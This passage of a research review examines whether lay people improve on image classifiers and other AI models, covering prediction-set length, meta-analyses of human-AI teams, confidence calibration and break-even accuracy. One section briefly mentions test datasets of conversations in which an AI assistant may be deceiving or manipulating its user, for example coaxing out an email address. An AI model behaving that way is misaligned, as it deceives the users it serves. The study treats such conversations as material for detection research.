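The experiment closest to this report's question is Straitouri and Rodriguez's. According to *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), which reuses their data, 16 people saw each picture, and each person had a list of a different length, from one label to all 16. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' design, this separates the effect of list length from the difficulty of the picture. However, longer lists were also more likely to contain the right label. All the lists came from the same 16 everyday classes, and the researchers did not vary how similar the classes were.

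Cresswell and colleagues came close to varying only the length of the list. They gave a new group of 50 people adaptive lists for the emotions task that had the same target coverage but averaged 2.77 labels instead of 2.49. Accuracy dropped from 59.1% to 56.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. People did about equally well on lists of the same length in both versions, but the longer version had fewer one-label lists. The researchers also state that more classes make a forced choice harder, but they did not test this.

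Babbar and colleagues used CIFAR-100, which has many groups of similar classes. They found that people trusted adaptive lists more than single labels. Zhang and colleagues note that the study had only 15 people in each group, too few to detect a difference in accuracy.

A better test could use the same dog photographs with lists of either three or ten breeds, always including the right one. The wrong breeds would either look similar to the right one or be obviously different. If a longer list mattered only when the added breeds looked similar, length alone would not be the problem. Running the test both with and without the full class list visible would show whether people are also affected by breeds missing from the list they choose from.

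### What a shorter list leaves for the person to do

The available evidence suggests that a short list removes much of the difficulty of having many classes. People don't have to remember 1,000 names or know in advance that a class exists. Zhang and colleagues' participants improved from 41% to 66% with adaptive lists, even though some lists had dozens of labels. But a list of 91 labels is not short, and people did not improve on the photographs with the longest lists.

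Shortening the list helps less when classes are similar, because a good network removes the labels that anyone could rule out and keeps those of classes that look alike. The formula from the 16-class study gives a rough estimate of the effect. If a person's sensitivity (d′) is 1.53 against each rival, cutting a list of 200 names to the right one and two rivals raises accuracy from 13% to 77%, provided that the remaining rivals are no harder to rule out than those removed. If they are look-alikes and d′ is only 0.47, as in the score-only group of the dog experiment, accuracy is about 47%. It falls to 45% if the list omits the right label 5% of the time, compared with 32% for a random guess from the same list.

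This is an extrapolation, since none of these experiments gave lay users short lists of dog breeds or bird species. The person's choice might still be no worse than the network's, because a network that lists three breeds may be right about its first choice less than half the time. But a person who picks the right breed 45% of the time would still be wrong more often than right. Adding example photographs of each listed breed may mainly make people more cautious, as the photographs of rival bird species did.

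Sometimes the person doesn't need to choose between the look-alikes. Hullman and colleagues describe a cautious rule of taking the action whose worst outcome across the labels on the list is least bad. Someone whose list contains two edible mushrooms and a poisonous one can leave the mushroom alone without knowing which it is. The rule doesn't help when the task is to name the species and every wrong name is equally bad.

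## Studies across tasks, and what stronger models change

Non-experts who checked the classifier's answers improved on it for everyday objects but rarely for dogs or birds. Research on other tasks can show whether this pattern is specific to photographs or whether people generally add little to a model that outperforms them.

### An average over 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To be included, an experiment had to measure how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

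Because the experiments used different measures, the researchers expressed each result as Hedges' g. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. If participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a g of 0.2 would mean a difference of two points.

On average, people with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07), so the combinations did not show complementarity on average. The results varied widely, and sampling error accounted for only about 2% of the variation, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task.

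Two features of the experiments explained part of this variation.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of person and AI (g) |
|---|---|
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| Person better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than person alone | −0.54 |

Showing an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

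Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the last two rows with the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues on fake reviews and birds. The AI was 73% accurate in both tasks. On fake reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, still less than the AI alone. On birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Lay users could not have scored 81% if they had to name one of 200 species, so that bird task must have been much easier than the ones in the accept-or-reject experiments.

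### Why it matters who is better alone

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who outperform the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. That is plausible, but the same pattern could arise if people prefer their own answers.

Suppose people adopt the AI's answer on half of the questions that only the AI gets right, and on a tenth of those that only they get right. If there are 10 questions of the first kind and 20 of the second, people gain five right answers and lose two, so they get three more right than they would alone. If there are instead 20 of the first kind and 10 of the second, they get 10 and 9 right, or 19 in all, which is one fewer than the AI alone. People choose equally well in both cases, but in the second they are compared with a more accurate AI, whose advice they underuse.

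Lay users checking bird species clearly belong in the "AI better" row, but the row describes a tendency, and even some image tasks are exceptions. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with 1,000 classes and the one with two species of sparrow, people were less accurate than the model on their own but seem to have become more accurate than it with its help. In both experiments, people could see something useful that the model had missed.

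The meta-analysis is also less informative about verification than about advice. It included only studies that scored people working alone, and someone who accepts or rejects labels has nothing to judge without the classifier. Most of the accept-or-reject experiments would therefore have qualified only if the researchers had also asked people to name the pictures.

### Newer AI systems, the same shortfall

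Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) followed up with *AutoAnalysis*, which covers generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text or images). They used AI agents to find and read the studies and extract their results, and plan to keep the analysis up to date the same way. The October 2026 version has 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis.

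People with AI help again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps with the earlier one, so it isn't good evidence that the shortfall has grown. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI's performance alone, so more than nine in ten could not show whether the AI would have done as well without the person.

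In this analysis, unlike the 2024 one, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. If the AI is usually better than the person, an explanation can produce such a gain just by making people follow the AI more often, much as nearest neighbours did in the dog experiment.

The new figures warrant caution because the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process and did the checking themselves. They also excluded simple classifiers, so the analysis provides little direct evidence about the image networks in the lay-user experiments. It still weakens the idea that a more capable AI is enough to make a person and an AI together perform better than either alone.

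### Nine sets of text questions

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at which questions people and a model get wrong. They gave 1,886 questions to GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model from 2025, and to 420 lay participants. The questions came from nine text datasets that covered factual searches, long stories, logic puzzles, graduate-level science and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. None involved image classification.

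The researchers dropped one of the factual datasets from the main analysis because the model was right 98.3% of the time, leaving too few mistakes for people to correct. On the 952 test questions from the other eight datasets, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer of several people 49.9%.

People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Five of the datasets had only 5 to 14 such questions each. The model was wrong on about 31% of all questions, so people correctly answered fewer than a third of those it missed. In the 2014–15 ImageNet study, the practised labeller's five picks included the right class for 71% of GoogLeNet's failures, although that test had much more lenient scoring.

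Knowing exactly when to use the people's answer would have raised accuracy to nearly 78%. Xu and colleagues tried several rules that used confidence to choose between the people's answer and the model's. One rule took the people's answer only if the model's confidence was below one cut-off and the people's was above another. The best rules reached 69.3% accuracy, a gain of 0.4 percentage points, or four questions out of 952. Three of the four were factual searches.

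The study had only an estimated 5.4% chance (its statistical power) of detecting such a small gain, barely above the 5% rate at which a test would find a difference when none exists. The participants also weren't strictly unaided, because they could search the internet and use other AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI alone. That may have made their mistakes more like the model's.

Even a real gain of this size might not be worth the effort. Participants took about three minutes per question, and at least three people answered each one. Ferrario and colleagues argue that researchers should aim for "efficient complementarity", which means considering the time and attention a gain requires as well as whether there is one.

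### What happened when people saw the model's answers

Xu and colleagues also tested whether help from the model made people better at catching its mistakes. They chose the questions on which the model was least confident and showed a new group of people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 test questions of this kind, people's individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%.

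The improvement came mainly from questions the model had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On questions it had answered incorrectly, accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which could have been due to chance. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

If we treat these two rates as acceptances of correct and wrong labels, sensitivity (d′) is 0.46 and the criterion (c) is −0.51, close to the 0.47 and −0.44 of the score-only group in the dog experiment. The match is partly a coincidence, since the first group could choose between two suggestions or give another answer. Still, it suggests that people who lack the knowledge to assess an answer may lean towards Yes and do only a little better than guessing, whatever the subject.

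Xu and colleagues found more promising differences between people and the model in two of the three deception datasets. In one, people detected attempts to manipulate the user socially, such as coaxing out an email address, while the model detected technical threats, such as suspicious links. In the other, their answers differed on about 60% of the questions.

The question was whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious, Yes or No, so whenever a person and the model disagreed, one of them had to be right. Two coins would appear highly complementary by this measure, because they would disagree half the time. People were right on only 42% of the questions in the second dataset, which is worse than chance, so much of the disagreement could have come from a habit of answering No. The model's confidence was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so it didn't help in deciding whom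 to believe.

### Confidence that separates right from wrong

*Beyond Accuracy* tested whether people make better use of a model's confidence when it is more informative, again without photographs to classify. On each of 100 trials, people watched a three-second animation of coloured dots and chose the most common of four colours. They then saw an AI's answer and confidence, could change their own answer, and found out which colour was correct.

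The researchers assigned 110 people to five AI assistants. Four were right 66% of the time and differed only in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, and an AUC of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

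| AI accuracy | AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Ideal user (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

When the AI's accuracy was held at 66%, better confidence estimates from the AI raised people's final accuracy from 67% to 78%. An assistant that was right only 55% of the time but had excellent confidence estimates led to better decisions than three of the more accurate assistants.

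The last column comes from the formula that the researchers derive for someone who makes the best use of the AI's confidence. If the AI is right with probability p and the person with probability h, final accuracy is

p·[1 − Φ(k)] + h·[p·Φ(k) + (1 − p)·Φ(k + d)]

where k = [logit(h) − logit(p)]/d − d/2. Here Φ is the area under the normal curve, as before, logit(x) is ln[x/(1 − x)], and d is the distance between the AI's average confidence when right and when wrong, on a logit scale and in standard deviations. The first term covers right answers that the person takes from the AI. The second covers cases in which the AI's confidence is too low and the person keeps their own answer.

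The formula treats people as equally sure of every answer. In practice their confidence varies, which can help them do better than the formula predicts. Even so, every group came within about four points of the prediction, probably because people had feedback after each of 100 trials. In the accept-or-reject experiments, people had a few practice questions at most, and in the dog experiment the choice of photographs made the score useless.

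This result also helps explain why the 2024 meta-analysis found no benefit from displaying confidence, since showing a confidence score matters less than whether the score distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

It would be risky to expect the same gains with similar classes. The formula assumes that people are as likely to be right when the AI is wrong as when the AI is right. That is reasonable for the dots, because every animation had the same mix of colours and the researchers controlled the AI's mistakes, but much less so for a crow that closely resembles another species. If the person has practically no chance of supplying the right answer, as with 200 bird classes, the formula gives the AI's own accuracy, however good the AI's confidence estimates are.

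Someone checking a label can still reject it without knowing the right name, so better confidence scores could help them. But better scores would also improve an automatic cut-off, leaving less for a person to add. Under the same normal-curve assumptions, if 66% of labels are correct, the best cut-off gives the right decision about 73% of the time with an AUC of 0.76 and about 95% of the time with an AUC of 0.99.

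### Break-even accuracy and newer image models

The high accuracy of newer image models is a problem for lay checks, because a check reduces the number of mistakes only when the model's accuracy is below the break-even accuracy. The table compares the break-even accuracies from the accept-or-reject experiments with some of the model results mentioned earlier.

| Photographs | Break-even accuracy of lay users | Accuracy of a stronger model |
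|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, all classes | 79–94% | 98.6% (2022) |
| 120 dog breeds | 61–83% | about 87% (2026) |
| 200 bird species | 71–90% | 88.6% (2023) |

The ranges reflect different displays and different mixes of photographs. For example, the highest figure for dogs is for people who saw nearest neighbours, and is adjusted to the natural mix. The 87% for dogs doesn't measure how well general vision-language models do without extra training for such images. The figures in the last column may not be the best available in late 2026.

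For ImageNet and dogs, the stronger model's accuracy is above the whole range of break-even accuracies. For birds, only one display had a break-even accuracy above 88.6%, and the group that used it saw the plain nearest neighbours chosen by a weaker classifier.

If a classifier is 98.6% accurate, even very good checkers would struggle to catch more errors than they introduce. Out of 10,000 labels, 140 would be wrong. If checkers caught half of these, they would have to reject no more than 70 of the 9,860 correct labels, or 0.7%, to avoid making more mistakes than they caught. Every group in the bird and object experiment rejected at least 3.7% of correct labels, which here would mean about 365 mistakes.

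People might become less strict if they knew how accurate the model was, but this would help little. People judging ImageNet labels without an explanation had a d′ of 1.94. At that level, the best possible cut-off would add about eight correct decisions in 10,000. Even this gain assumes that a stronger model's mistakes are as easy to spot as the older network's.

### Could the remaining mistakes be easier for people?

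The case for keeping a person depends on what kind of mistakes the model still makes. A model might be nearly perfect on ordinary photographs and still fail in ways that anyone would notice. The major errors reported in the 2022 ImageNet review give some support for this, as do the noisy pictures that most people could classify but most networks could not.

But Tsipras and colleagues' crowd workers found fewer errors to reject in the more accurate networks. Networks overtook the best human labeller only on organisms, which lay users find hardest to check. So for dogs and birds, it seems more likely that a stronger model will leave mistakes that lay users can't see.

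Suppose a bird classifier is right 90% of the time on 200 species, and people accept 93% of its correct labels and reject 39% of its wrong ones, roughly as one group did in the bird experiment. Out of 1,000 photographs of those species, people would catch 39 wrong labels but reject 63 correct ones, so the check would do harm. Unusual photographs could change this result, because accuracy on a benchmark applies only to photographs like those in it.

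Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 photographs show a squirrel, an empty feeder or something else that isn't on the list, and that the classifier gives each of them the name of a bird. People would surely reject nearly all of these labels, say 95%. They would catch 95 wrong labels among these 100 photographs and 35 among the birds, and reject 57 correct ones. The same check would now prevent 73 more mistakes than it caused, with no change in the classifier or in people's knowledge of birds.

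This example favours the person in one respect, because an automatic rule might also reject many of the odd photographs if the classifier gave them low scores, and a general vision-language model may be able to recognise that a picture contains no bird. The person's advantage depends on the model confidently making mistakes that are obvious to people. Measuring how common these mistakes are with current models would require photographs that people actually submit, rather than a collection such as CUB-200, in which the birds are clear and centred.

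### Checking a name in the field

Someone using an app to identify a bird often knows more about it than a participant in an online experiment would. They may have watched it move, heard it call and seen how big it was. A useful check requires information the classifier lacks, and these details may not be in the photograph. But the user may also have only a blurred picture of a distant bird and strongly want it to be rare, which would make them more willing to accept an exciting wrong name.

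The interviews with users of the bird app Merlin did not measure how often users accepted or rejected the right names. To measure this, researchers would need to record the app's suggestion, the user's decision and an identification by an expert who hadn't seen either.

The last condition matters because many wildlife records have no known answer to compare them with. If other users confirm a name after seeing the app's suggestion, they may all be repeating the same mistake, and their agreement would make the app and its users look more accurate than they are. An expert working only from the photograph may not be able to name the species, and excluding those records would remove some of the cases where the user's own observation was most valuable.
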